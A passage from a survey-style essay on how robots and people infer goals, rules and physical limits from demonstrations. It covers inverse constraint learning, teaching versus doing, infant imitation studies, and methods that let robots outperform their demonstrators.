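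Telling an inability from a rule requires demonstrators who differ in what they *can* do, not just in what they want. One method for learning from many demonstrators, described earlier, treats a place that people with different goals all avoid as physically out of reach. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) interprets shared avoidance as evidence of a social norm. If ten lorry drivers with different destinations all avoided the same place, both interpretations would fit equally well.

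The same paper also uses people's reactions to each other as evidence. In its littering scenario, the inferred probability of a norm rose when someone complied with it or someone else enforced it, and fell otherwise. In the short cut example, a resident scolding someone for driving through is good evidence of a rule, since the car obviously fits.

A car that does use the street is evidence against the rule, but people break rules, and some have no choice. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) cites the principle that "ought" implies "can", by which a person who can't comply with a norm has no obligation to. If the main road is flooded, a car in the residents' street is very weak evidence about whether the rule exists.

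Researchers have tested whether learned limits carry over to new situations, but some of these tests change only the surroundings. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), a simulated agent learned to keep its distance from a wall and then did so along a differently shaped wall. *ILCL* (2025) learns rules about the order of events and tests them in 18 new, randomly generated environments. Such tests are valuable because copying behaviour can fail badly. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), plain imitation did as well as the paper's own method until the environment changed, and then became unsafe. In the short-cut example, though, tests like these would check whether the learner recognises a residents' street in another town, but not whether it knows if the bridge matters for a car.

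In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) vary the vehicle in an example where a driver must not hit a tree. A car that turns slowly also has to stay out of an area in front of the tree, because from there it can no longer avoid a crash. Safe drivers of that car never enter the area, whether or not a rule forbids it, so their demonstrations can't show whether the rule covers only the tree or the area as well.

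Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference recovers the whole area from which a crash is inevitable. That area reflects both a rule (don't hit the tree) and an inability (this car can't turn in time). They then simulated two cars steering round a circular obstacle, one with about twice the other's range of control over speed and turning, and used about 200 demonstrations from each. The learned forbidden zone was larger for the less agile car, so a more agile car that adopted it would keep further from the obstacle than necessary. Transfer in the other direction is less of a problem, because demonstrations from a car that can turn and stop almost instantly reveal little more than the obstacle's position. A less agile car's safety margin can be calculated from that.

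They suggest learning a forbidden zone from each of several vehicles and keeping only the part that all of them avoid. They haven't tested this, but it is the same idea as watching both lorries and cars. When people are the demonstrators, the method would miss the residents' rule if even one car driver ignored it. It would also miss a rule that applies only to lorries. A learner in a low lorry would still need to follow that rule, though a learner in a car could safely ignore it.

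Collecting demonstrations takes time and effort, so it helps to choose whom to watch. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of learning a reward function that still holds when the machine or its environment behaves differently. Their learner first watches the expert once under each available set of conditions, then picks the conditions that should reduce its remaining uncertainty most. In experiments, choosing this way significantly reduced the number of demonstrations it needed. Likewise, a learner that has watched ten lorry trips and wants to know about the short cut should watch a car next.

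### Asking, and being told

The quickest test is to ask the driver. "I don't fit" and "I'm not allowed" are easy to tell apart, but a driver who has always followed the rule may not know whether her lorry fits.

Knowing a rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. *NormAct* (2026) tested artificial agents on everyday tasks that involved an unspoken norm, such as staying out of private rooms. Without a hint, the agents complied in 24.7% of trials, and in 779 of 1,650 trials they reached the goal while breaking the norm. A hint about the general kind of norm raised compliance to 43.9%, and a specific hint raised it to 63.8%. As the hints became clearer, the agents overlooked the norm less often but had more trouble reconciling it with the task. Even with the specific hint, they achieved the goal and kept the norm in only about half of the trials.

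### Rules that people sometimes break

Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to stay within the limit. If the driver uses the street once in a hundred trips, the method can no longer infer that anything keeps her out. That trip proves that the lorry fits, at least with that day's load, but the other 99 still suggest a rule.

To handle such cases, researchers distinguish *hard* constraints, which allow no violations, from *soft* ones, which allow some. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, the agent may break a soft constraint on some trips as long as the average penalty for its violations stays below a threshold. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) instead sets a penalty for each violation. In its simulated grids, an agent loses 4 points for a straight step and 50 for breaking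 a rule, so to get the best score it should break a rule to save 13 straight steps but not 12.

Their method estimates these penalties by comparing the reward function that best explains the demonstrations with the one that ignores the rules. It can also assign a penalty to a feature, such as the colour of a square, and apply it to a new grid. This could help the learner work out why the lorry driver avoids the short cut, if it has seen her on many streets. Some of those streets will have only a residents' sign or only a bridge, so the learner can check which of the two she avoids.

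Glazier and colleagues also asked how an agent should weigh its aim against a rule. People often favour a compromise, but the obvious method can't reproduce this. It computes how likely each action would be for an agent that ignores the rules and for one that takes them into account, then averages the two. Suppose the driver can take the whole short cut, cut across one corner of the residential area, or stay on the main road. If only speed matters, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the rule matters too, they are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. However the learner weights the two sets, the compromise of cutting the corner stays at 1/3, and one of the other routes is always at least as likely.

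As an alternative, they used a psychological model called multi-alternative decision field theory. In this model, a person compares the options on one consideration at a time, adding up preferences as their attention switches between considerations, until time runs out or one option is far enough ahead. Under this model, the corner can become the preferred option. Across 100 random grids, agents that used this model took shorter paths and broke fewer rules than those that used the weighted average.

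That is a good result for the agents, but it doesn't show that they make trade-offs as people do. A program generated all the demonstrations by computing the best route under the penalties, and Glazier and colleagues left experiments with people for later. The test that makes the detour more burdensome assumes that the demonstrator has a stable limit on how much they will put up with to avoid breaking a rule. A person late with an urgent delivery may not have one.

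## Demonstrations performed in order to teach

The lorry driver was only trying to reach the shop and did not care who was watching. A driving instructor might take a longer route because her pupil needs to see what she does at a roundabout. An observer who assumes that the instructor wants to reach the shop quickly will wrongly attribute the detour to a mistake or a constraint.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes *doing* a task from *showing* someone how to do it. A teacher chooses actions for what the observer will learn from them as well as for what they achieve. In the paper's example, a cook who has just handled raw chicken may make sure that a beginner in the kitchen sees her wash her hands thoroughly, so that the beginner learns to keep raw meat away from other food.

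### Infants whom the adult addressed or ignored

In the original blanket experiment, the adult behaved like a teacher. Király and colleagues studied 69 infants aged 14 months to test whether this mattered. The adult's hands were either free or holding the blanket, and she either addressed or ignored the infant.

In one condition, the adult sat about a metre from the infant, called the infant by name and made eye contact between head touches. In the other, the infant was playing on the floor with a parent, about two metres from the table. The adult walked in without looking at or speaking to the infant, and rang a buzzer to get its attention. A colleague behind a one-way mirror switched on a hidden light when the infant was watching, so the adult could time her three head touches without looking round. Every infant got the lamp ten minutes later.

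| | Copied, hands free | Copied, hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the infant | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Adult ignored the infant | 5 of 17 | 8 of 18 |

The blanket reduced copying only when the adult addressed the infant, and this dependence was statistically significant. This result counts against distraction, motor resonance and the original version of rational imitation as explanations of the head touch, because all three predict less copying when the adult's hands are occupied, whether or not she addresses the infant.

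The evidence that addressing infants makes them copy an unexplained action is weaker. When the adult's hands were free, 65% of the addressed infants copied and 29% of the ignored ones did, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The significant result also depends on the hands-occupied groups, where the ignored infants copied more often than the addressed ones, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The conditions also differed in ways other than whether the infants were addressed. The ignored infants were further away, and their procedure left out the shiver and the remark about the cold, an omission that may also have affected the study by Heimann and colleagues.

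How the infants copied suggests they had learned a goal and weren't repeating a movement. Of the 28 who used their heads, only 3 first did so with the forehead, as the adult had. Ten used the mouth, others used the nose or a cheek, and 8 just brought their heads close to the lamp. All the infants in the experiment used their hands first.

In a second experiment, the adult addressed all 45 infants and kept her hands free. For 14 of them, she stopped about two centimetres short of the lamp, which stayed dark, and only one copied her. The others saw the lamp light up and came back a week later. Nine of 13 copied the head touch with the adult in the room, and 9 of 18 copied it without her there. Király and colleagues conclude that infants copy mainly to learn and not to please the adult. The copying in her absence supports this, but the groups are too small to rule out a fairly large social effect.

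### Natural pedagogy

These experiments grew out of Csibra and Gergely's theory of *natural pedagogy*, which holds that human infants are disposed to learn from people who address them. *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* (Mattos and Hinzen, 2015) divides this disposition into three parts. Infants notice signals that someone is addressing them, they expect that person to refer to something, and they assume that what they learn applies to that kind of thing in general. Psychologists call these signals *ostensive*. *Meaning as mentalization* lists eye contact, taking turns with the infant and the special way adults talk to babies.

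The theory starts from the difficulty of learning human customs by watching. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Gergely and Csibra think teaching evolved because the purpose of many human actions had become hard to see. Király and colleagues give the example of cutlery. Children find it easier to eat with their hands, so an observer who expects people to act efficiently would have no reason to learn to use a fork.

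On this account, an infant who sees the head touch as a lesson looks for something worth learning in it. If the adult's hands are occupied with a blanket, the infant learns that touching the lamp lights it, and the blanket explains why she used her head. If the adult's hands are free, nothing explains why she used her head, so the infant adds a more specific goal, which is to touch the lamp *with the head*. Infants then pursue both goals, which would explain why they go on to use their heads after lighting the lamp by hand.

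Older children also learn more from an action when someone presents it to them. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2012 experiment in which an adult was tidying up and a magnetic block landed on some paperclips. She either dropped it and said "Oops!", placed it there deliberately without comment, or told the child to watch before placing it there. The children then got similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds tried hardest to pick up paperclips with their blocks when the adult had told them to watch, and there was no detectable difference between the other two conditions. Three-year-olds didn't show this pattern.

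Critics doubt that ostensive signals do more than attract attention. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, found that 6-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object if she had first looked them in the eye or looked down and shivered, but not if she had only looked down. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* reports evidence on the other side. In an earlier study, infants of about the same age followed an adult's gaze after eye contact or infant-directed speech, but not after an animation that covered her face. Another team replicated this in Vanuatu.

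The gaze studies therefore conflict, and they don't test copying. In the lamp experiment, a buzzer drew the ignored infants' attention, and they watched the adult for about as long as the addressed infants did. This makes attention a less likely explanation of that experiment's result, although an infant can look at something for a long time without learning much from it.

*The cultural evolution of teaching* argues against the claim that infants are born with a special disposition to learn from teachers. It argues that general social tendencies are enough, and notes that infants don't consistently prefer direct eye contact to an averted gaze. But learners, including robots, have good reason to distinguish lessons from ordinary behaviour, whether or not that ability is innate.

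### Copying steps that visibly do nothing

Children also copy actions that they should be able to see are useless, which psychologists call *over-imitation*. Horner and Whiten found it in 2005, in the experiment with the stick and the transparent box that Lopes and colleagues later simulated. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* notes that many later studies have found it in children from about 14 months of age. *The role of parietal cortex in overimitation* describes a typical version in which an adult strokes a puzzle box with a feather before taking a toy out of it. Children stroke the box too, even when the experimenter asks them to get the toy as fast as they can.

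One explanation is that children are mistaken about causes, and assume that whatever an adult does deliberately is necessary. Lyons and colleagues proposed this in 2007, and found that four-year-olds did not copy useless steps that could only have worked if objects affected each other without touching. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites a study in which children copied a useless step less often if the adult used a different tool for it than for the step that worked. Both results make sense if children copy steps that could plausibly have an effect.

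But mistaken beliefs can't be the whole explanation. In a 2012 study by Kenward, which Király and colleagues discuss, preschoolers copied steps they had already found to be unnecessary. Kenward concluded that they saw these steps as the proper way to do the task. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do, even though adults should be harder to fool.

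Children may also copy to get on with the person they are copying. Nielsen and Blank had one adult demonstrate a task with useless steps and another demonstrate it without them. Four-year-olds performed the useless steps more often when the adult who had demonstrated those steps handed over the box used in the task. They still performed some when the other adult handed it over, so wanting to please the first adult doesn't fully account for their copying.

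Teaching isn't necessary for over-imitation either. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found it in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the person they copied. Each explanation may be right about some cases. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation* points out that researchers use very different tasks and ways of scoring, which makes it hard to tell how much over-imitation each explanation accounts for.

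Whether a learner should copy the useless step depends on which explanation is right. If the adult strokes the box because that is how people in her community open it, she intends the stroke and the learner should copy it. If she strokes it out of habit, the learner loses nothing by leaving it out.

### Choosing an action for what an observer will infer

Ho and colleagues describe the difference between doing and showing mathematically. Suppose someone teaches "even numbers" with three examples. A random draw is as likely to produce 2, 2 and 2 as 2, 18 and 202, but a beginner who sees the first set may think the lesson is about the number two. A good teacher picks examples that fit the intended lesson but not the others a learner might infer.

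The calculation has three stages. It starts with a *literal observer*, who assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task and infers the goal with Bayes' rule, as in the lamp example. The teacher then chooses a trajectory according to what this observer would conclude:

P(trajectory | goal, teaching) = P(goal | trajectory)<sup>alpha</sup> ÷ the sum of P(goal | trajectory)<sup>alpha</sup> over every trajectory

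The probabilities on the right are the literal observer's. *Alpha* works like beta and measures how reliably the teacher picks the clearest trajectory. In the last stage, an observer who knows the demonstration is meant to teach applies Bayes' rule again, using the teacher's probabilities instead of those of someone doing the task.

A small example uses a grid with two rows of three squares. A woman walks from her gate, at the left end of the bottom row, to her front door at the right end, while a guest watches. The bottom row is pavement and the top row is grass, with a wall between the two middle squares. She can take two steps along the pavement, or a four-step detour across all three squares of grass. The guest considers it equally likely that she just wants to reach the door or that she wants to reach it without stepping on the grass. Each step lowers her reward by 1, and each square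 of grass lowers it by 1 more if she wants to avoid the grass. Beta is 1 and alpha is 2.

| | Pavement | Detour over the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice if she is just walking home and the grass doesn't matter | 88% | 12% |
| Her choice if she is just walking home and keeps off the grass | 99% | 1% |
| Literal observer's probability that the grass doesn't matter | 47% | 95% |
| Her choice if she is teaching that the grass doesn't matter | 20% | 80% |
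| Her choice if she is teaching that people should keep off it | 99% | 1% |
| Probability that the grass doesn't matter, if the guest knows she is teaching | 17% | 99% |

The detour is a poor way to reach the door, but it almost rules out the rival goal, because someone who keeps off the grass would rarely take it. A guest who knows that she is teaching also learns something different from seeing her stay on the pavement. She could easily have shown that the grass was harmless, so the guest has reason to think that she wants people to stay off it.

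The teacher in this formula cares only about being understood, so she would take a forty-step detour as readily as a shorter route if both were equally clear. In *Communication in Action*, the teacher weighs the observer's beliefs against the practical results of her actions, so she won't take a long detour to make a minor point.

### How people change what they do when they teach

People do take such detours. In the first experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. Entering a goal already revealed its location, but the people showing it still preferred routes that pointed to one goal early on. For each of two goals, they took such a route in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. They swerved more often on the way to the third goal,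 which the model hadn't predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to signal that they were heading straight for it.

In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which was either safe or lost them points. Those demonstrating in order to teach visited a greater variety of safe colours and stepped back and forth between them. On average, they made 1.38 return visits to tiles, compared with 0.10 for those just doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program that did not account for teaching learned the colours' values better from the teaching routes than from the others.

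A later experiment in *Communication in Action* tested whether teachers count on observers to reason about intentions. Its 80 participants crossed grids with green tiles that could let them jump over the next square, which was sometimes red and carried a penalty. On some grids the green tiles usually worked, and on others they usually failed. Participants who had to show a partner which kind of grid they were on jumped more often, and a larger share of their jumps risked landing on red. Even if such a jump fails, it can be informative to an observer who considers the jumper's intentions as well as where she lands, because a sensible person would try it only if she expected it to work.

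### A teacher whose hands are free

A teacher can send a message through her choice of means only if she has more than one available. The next table shows how much this matters in the lamp example. It applies the teaching formula with the earlier rewards and priors, setting beta to 1 and alpha to 2.

| Probability that using her head matters | Hands free | Hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| She is just lighting the lamp | 71.8% | 30.5% |
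| She is teaching | 83.0% | 29.9% |

When the adult's hands are free, an observer who learns that she is teaching becomes more confident that the head matters, because using her hand would have been the clearest way to teach that only the light matters. When her hands are full, she would have to use her head to teach either lesson, so the observer learns almost nothing more about whether the head matters from knowing that she is teaching.

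This depends on her being a good teacher. If alpha is 1, she chooses less carefully and would use her head 22% of the time even when she wanted to teach only about the light. The figure for free hands then falls to 61%, lower than if she hadn't been teaching.

Ho and colleagues ran a similar calculation for the addressed and ignored infants, treating the addressed ones as observers who know that the adult is teaching. In the model, as in the results, addressing the infants increases copying when the adult's hands are free and reduces it when they are occupied, because the lesson is then more clearly about the light. The results support the model only in their general pattern, and the observed reduction could easily be due to chance.

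### Taking doing for showing, and showing for doing

An observer can be wrong about whether someone is teaching. Suppose the woman walks home along the pavement because it is shorter. A guest who thinks she is teaching will put the probability that the grass doesn't matter at 17%, even though her route is hardly evidence either way. If she stays on the pavement to teach the guest to keep off the grass, but the guest thinks she is just walking home, the guest will miss the lesson and put that probability at 47%.

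Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that when a robot and a person want the same outcome, mistaking someone who is just doing the task for a teacher is at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for someone who is just doing the task. A literal robot, which assumes the person is just doing the task, does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who is just doing the task, since otherwise the teacher would not be improving on just doing it. When the person is just doing the task, a literal robot does at least as well as any other robot, because its assumption is correct. A literal robot watching a teacher therefore does at least as well as a robot that wrongly assumes it is being taught.

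They then tested both kinds of robot on the routes that people had taken across the coloured tiles. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching when people were teaching, though that difference could be chance. The proof doesn't predict this, because it assumes that the robot has an accurate model of how people teach.

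Part of the reason is that not everyone who sets out to teach does so in the way the model predicts. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. According to the simulation, the robot that expected teaching should still have been more accurate, so people must depart from the model in other ways too. Giving the robot a better model of the mixture didn't help. A model can get better at predicting which routes people take without getting better at inferring their goals from those routes.

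Human observers gain a little from knowing that someone is teaching. In *Communication in Action*, new participants watched the recorded routes across the coloured tiles. Their odds of judging a colour correctly were about 50% higher if the demonstrator had been teaching, and about 14% higher if the experimenters had told them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. With the jumping tiles, the teachers' routes roughly doubled the observers' odds of being right, but telling observers that they were watching a lesson had no effect.

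## Pursuing the inferred goal by other means

A learner that has worked out what a demonstrator wanted still has to achieve it, usually with a different body and different options. For example, a robot that takes over from the person with the tray could carry the food in a compartment and keep its arms free for the door. Infants also adapted the head touch, and some used their mouths instead of their foreheads.

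The learner needs the demonstrator's choice set to infer the reward function, but it should then pick the trajectory in its own choice set with the highest inferred reward, whether or not that trajectory resembles the demonstration. At this stage, a constraint on the demonstrator matters only if it also applies to the learner. Many robots, however, learn directly from what the demonstrator did, without inferring a reward function.

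### Why copying keeps the constraint

Suppose a demonstrator on a three-by-three grid can move only right or down, and has to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. She goes right twice and then down twice. The learner can also move diagonally, so it could get there in two moves through the centre.

The simplest way to train the learner is *behavioural cloning*, which teaches it to produce the demonstrator's action in each state. A learner trained this way will go right twice and down twice. A more elaborate method trains a second network to distinguish the demonstrator's pairs of states and actions from the learner's, and rewards the learner when the network fails to do so. That learner also has to move right and down, because the network could identify a diagonal move as the learner's.

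Matching only the states and ignoring the actions doesn't solve this. A learner that matches state transitions gets credit for making the same moves between squares as the demonstrator. The diagonal path goes from the corner to the centre and from the centre to the goal, and she made neither move. If the learner matches only the squares she visited, the centre still counts against it. Her constraint determined where she went as well as how she moved, so both kinds of matching favour the long way round. State matching does help when a constraint affects only how the demonstrator produces a movement, for example which buttons she has to press.

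Other methods translate the demonstrator's actions into ones the robot can perform. Li and colleagues, who study people steering robots with a joystick, point out that these methods are also meant to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, even though the robot might do better.

### Rewarding progress towards the goal

Li and colleagues instead reward the robot for getting closer to the goal, however it does so. They give each state in a demonstration a value based on how many steps the demonstrator still had to take. The goal has the value 1, and each step further back multiplies the value by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.95. In a demonstration of 32 steps, the start then has the value 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or 0.19, and the halfway point has the value 0.44. A neural network learns to predict these values from the states alone. The robot's reward for a move is the resulting change in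 value.

These rewards add up to the value at the end minus the value at the start, so every route from the start to the goal earns the same total of 0.81. The robot prefers a short route because it discounts later rewards.

An earlier version of this method penalised the robot for trying new routes, including short cuts. It pushed values towards zero for states that the robot reached by itself, so that the network wouldn't overrate unfamiliar places. If the robot left the demonstrated route at the start, the value would therefore fall from 0.19 to about zero.

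To avoid this, Li and colleagues first estimate which values they can trust. They run the network several times on the same state, each time with some randomly chosen parts switched off. They treat the value as reliable if the outputs vary less than they do for the demonstrator's most uncertain state.

The robot then looks for stretches of its own path that begin and end in reliable states, and fills in the values of the states in between. Suppose it leaves the demonstrated route at the start, crosses unfamiliar squares and rejoins the route 16 moves later, 8 steps from the goal. The demonstrator took 24 steps to reach that point. The method spreads these 24 steps evenly over the robot's 16 moves, so each move counts as one and a half steps. Halfway along the shortcut, the robot's square gets the value of a place 20 steps from the goal, which is 0.36. When the robot next considers this path,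 it will therefore rate it as a quick way forward.

Early in training, the method usually replaces the filled-in values with zero, and it uses them more as training continues. When Li and colleagues left out this precaution in a simulated grasping task, the robot relied too heavily on its first guesses and failed to learn the task.

### Faster than the demonstrator

In their grid experiment, the demonstrator could move in four directions and the learner in eight. The single demonstration ran along the top row and down the right-hand column in 32 steps, while the learner's shortest possible route took 24. The learner averaged 25.2 steps, and every other method they tried averaged more than 32. However, its average rose to 33.5 when they trained the network on the demonstration for ten rounds instead of two before the learner began to explore.

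A second experiment used a simulated maze in which the learner controls the acceleration of a moving point. The demonstrator could use only a tenth of the available acceleration in each direction and took 264 steps on average. The learner could use all of it and took about 100.

| How the learner was trained | Reached the goal | Actions beyond the demonstrator's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 12% | 69% |
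| Matching states and actions | 69% | 71% |
| Matching state transitions | 51% | 100% |
| Progress reward with interpolation | 100% | 100% |

A learner can exceed the demonstrator's limit without benefiting. The learner that matched state transitions exceeded the limit with every action but still reached the goal only about half the time.

An agent using the earlier progress reward, which lacked the confidence estimates and filled-in values, took 113 steps in this maze, so most of the gain over the demonstrator came from rewarding progress and allowing stronger acceleration. The confidence estimates and filled-in values mattered much more in the grid, where the shortcut led through squares the demonstrator had never visited.

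Li and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm, which had to grasp a cube and lift it slightly. People had given 550 demonstrations in a simulator, using a game controller that moved the gripper along one axis at a time. The arm took 12 seconds when trained with the new method, compared with 100 seconds when trained by behavioural cloning. That is about eight times faster, though Li and colleagues describe it as ten times. The task was simpler than most household jobs, because the gripper always pointed down and the cube started in one of three fixed positions.

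### What a reward for arriving leaves out

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method only suits tasks with a clear end state. Even in those tasks, it can discard things the demonstrator cared about along the way. Suppose a user carries a full cup across a table and keeps it level throughout. The earlier method would give tilted states values close to zero because she never visited them, so the robot would keep the cup level without having learned why. The new method can give those states high values, as long as the robot's path ends in a state like one of hers. If a faster path tilts the cup halfway but spills nothing that the robot can detect, the robot will learn to tilt it.

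The step that finds the short cut also removes this protection. It treats squares that the demonstrator couldn't reach diagonally the same way as a lawn that she could have crossed but chose not to. The reward doesn't distinguish a rule she followed from a limit on what she could do, so a designer has to find that out separately.

Li and colleagues say their simulated speed limits imitate real situations in which people keep a fast robot slow "for safety and reliability". If that is why the demonstrator moved slowly, the learner should usually keep to the limit too, but in the maze it broke the limit with every action. In two simulated tasks with a robot arm, Li and colleagues also left velocity out of the network's input because this improves performance. The learned reward therefore could not have included a preference for moving slowly, even if every demonstrator had one. A speed cap would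 have to be built into the robot's own choice set.

### Whether a step was part of the goal

A learner that makes its own plan must also know which of the demonstrator's steps it can leave out. Huang and colleagues studied this using a case in which a person puts a box of crackers in storage, perhaps only to make room to move a bowl.

Their method applies the principle of rational action to the box's path. It estimates the shortest path that would have put the box in storage and the shortest one that would have cleared the space the bowl later passes through. With equal priors, the probability of each purpose is proportional to:

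exp(cost of the shortest path for that purpose − cost of the observed path − cost of anything still left to do)

In the ambiguous case, the box ends up both in storage and out of the way, so nothing is left to do for either purpose. The cost of the observed path is the same for both, so it cancels out. The comparison then depends only on the shortest path for each purpose, and the purpose with the longer one is more likely. If clearing the way would have cost 2 units and reaching the storage area 4, storage is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely to have been the purpose, because someone who just wanted the box out of the way could have put it down sooner.

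This reasoning fails for people who move things further than they need to. A cautious cook may put the box in storage to leave plenty of room, and the method will infer that she wanted it there. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the demonstrator is trying to make the goal clear. The method therefore suits lessons better than videos of people just cooking.

They tested it on 96 videos of people performing 24 cooking tasks in a mock-up kitchen. In every task a box or bottle blocked one of the steps, and in half of the tasks the blocking object's new location was part of the goal. The method recovered the exact goal 47% of the time, compared with 26% for the best earlier method. A version that considered only storage, and not clearing the way, did so 29% of the time. Treating everything that was true at the end as part of the goal never recovered the exact goal.

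A robot arm then used a goal inferred from one of the videos to cook tinned meat in a real kitchen. The person in the video had moved a sugar box out of the way. The real kitchen also had a sugar box, but it wasn't blocking anything, so the robot left it alone. A robot that copied the person's steps would have moved it unnecessarily.

### Writing the intention as a program

Huang and colleagues compare two purposes for each step. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, consider a much wider range by writing each possible intention as a short program. The program takes a description of the objects in a scene and returns goals, the order in which to achieve them, and constraints to satisfy along the way. For example, a program for placing utensils upright in a pot in order of size finds whatever utensils are present and sorts them, so it also works in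 a kitchen with different utensils, where a planner finds new movements to carry it out.

A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, proposes candidate programs after one to three demonstrations. The planner scores them, and the model uses the scores to suggest better ones. A candidate gets no credit unless the demonstration achieved what the program specifies. The planner then generates other ways to achieve the same result and checks whether the demonstrator's way was a sensible choice among them. A detour is evidence that the demonstrator wanted something along the way only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been better.

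A program also scores higher if it explains details that would otherwise be coincidences. Suppose someone keeps a mug upright while moving it onto a coaster. If only 5% of the efficient ways to put it there keep it upright, the demonstration is 20 times as likely when staying upright is part of the intention. The same arithmetic applies to the lorry driver who never takes the short cut. The method can therefore preserve how a task was done, which a reward only for reaching the end state would lose.

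It also has the lorry driver's problem. A planner generates the alternatives, and the 5% is right only if the demonstrator had the same options. If her interface always kept the gripper level, the mug would have stayed upright whatever she wanted. If the planner didn't include that constraint, the upright mug would be mistaken for her preference.

Zandonati and colleagues first tested the method on 35 simulated tasks that involved arranging coloured shapes. In one task, the demonstrator put the largest triangle in the top right corner and then the other triangles in the bottom left. The researchers compared the method with a vision-language model that wrote programs without the planner's scores. The table gives the share of new arrangements in which the inferred program produced the right result.

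| Tasks and demonstrations | With the planner's scores | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 25 spatial tasks, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| 25 spatial tasks, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| 10 tasks with more complex rules, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

Extra demonstrations helped much more when the planner scored the candidates, probably because the scores show which explanations the new demonstrations rule out. The tasks were hard for people too. The 23 people whose answers counted often described the task incorrectly, and the method did better after three demonstrations than these people did after one.

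In tests with a real robot arm, people wore a virtual-reality headset and steered the arm through four long sorting and tidying tasks. The method found the right program for three of the four tasks, whether it had one demonstration or three. In computer reconstructions of new real-world scenes, its plans achieved the demonstrator's goal 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the rationality scores, the figure after three demonstrations was 10%. When the real arm carried out such plans, it also missed or dropped some objects.

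The difference between 57% and 10% is good evidence that comparing a demonstration with its alternatives helps a robot generalise, but four tasks are too few to estimate how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

The method also can't infer a goal that the demonstrator never achieves. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then puts it down somewhere else, the method assigns zero probability to the intention to put it on the coaster. Zandonati and colleagues accept this because it makes the calculation much faster. The method can still infer the goal if someone first puts the mug in the wrong place and then moves it to the coaster. But if she drops the mug on the way, a robot using this method can't infer where she meant to put it.

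### Robots with an intention layer

Most robots that learn from large collections of human video don't compare the demonstrator's action with alternatives, but some recent ones have an intermediate stage that their designers call intention. *GazeVLA* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the point a person is looking at as the intention. People usually look at an object before they reach for it, and a gaze point doesn't depend on whether a hand or a gripper does the reaching.

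They combined 13 collections of first-person video, with more than 150 million frames in total. Their model receives an image and a written instruction, predicts where a person would look, and generates the robot's movements from that prediction. To see how much the gaze point mattered, they replaced it with other points while the robot collected fruit in a basket.

| Point given to the robot | Success |
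|---|---|
| The model's predicted gaze | 65% |
| A person's actual gaze | 65% |
| A point chosen by a vision-language model | 50% |
| None | 40% |
| A random point | 25% |

The robot clearly uses the gaze point, since it performs worse with a random point than with none. A predicted point is as useful as a real one in this task. The evidence from a simpler pick-and-place task is weaker. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with the gaze stage and 16 of 20 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

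Li, Xiong and colleagues describe their approach as a move from what people do to why they do it, but their experiments don't test this claim. The written instruction already gives the robot its task, and the gaze point only helps it find the next place to act. Someone who moves a box into storage looks at the box whether she wants it in storage or just wants it out of the way, so even perfect gaze prediction wouldn't distinguish the two goals.

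Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human-Intention Priors from Large-Scale Human Demonstrations for Robotic Manipulation*, use hand movements instead. They cut 2.2 million short clips from human videos and reconstructed wrist position and the angles of 15 finger joints. Their model first predicts a path through space, then a human hand movement along it (the stage they call the "intention expert"), and finally the robot's action. The robot doesn't have to copy the predicted hand pose, and robot training can't overwrite what the intention expert has learned from people.

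In simulated tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate, the model succeeded 52.1% of the time with the path alone and 62.7% with the hand stage added. Protecting the earlier stages from robot training raised this to 66.1%. Knowing how human hands move seems to help a robot handle objects, even when its gripper is quite different from a hand.

But this stage learns the movements people made, including those their circumstances forced on them. If the people in the videos often open doors awkwardly because they are carrying something, the model learns to predict awkward movements. It has no step for inferring what they would have done with their hands free. The language labels don't provide this information either. Xie and colleagues had Google's Gemini model describe the clips, so the labels don't include people's own accounts of what they were trying to do.

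### Testing the inference by itself

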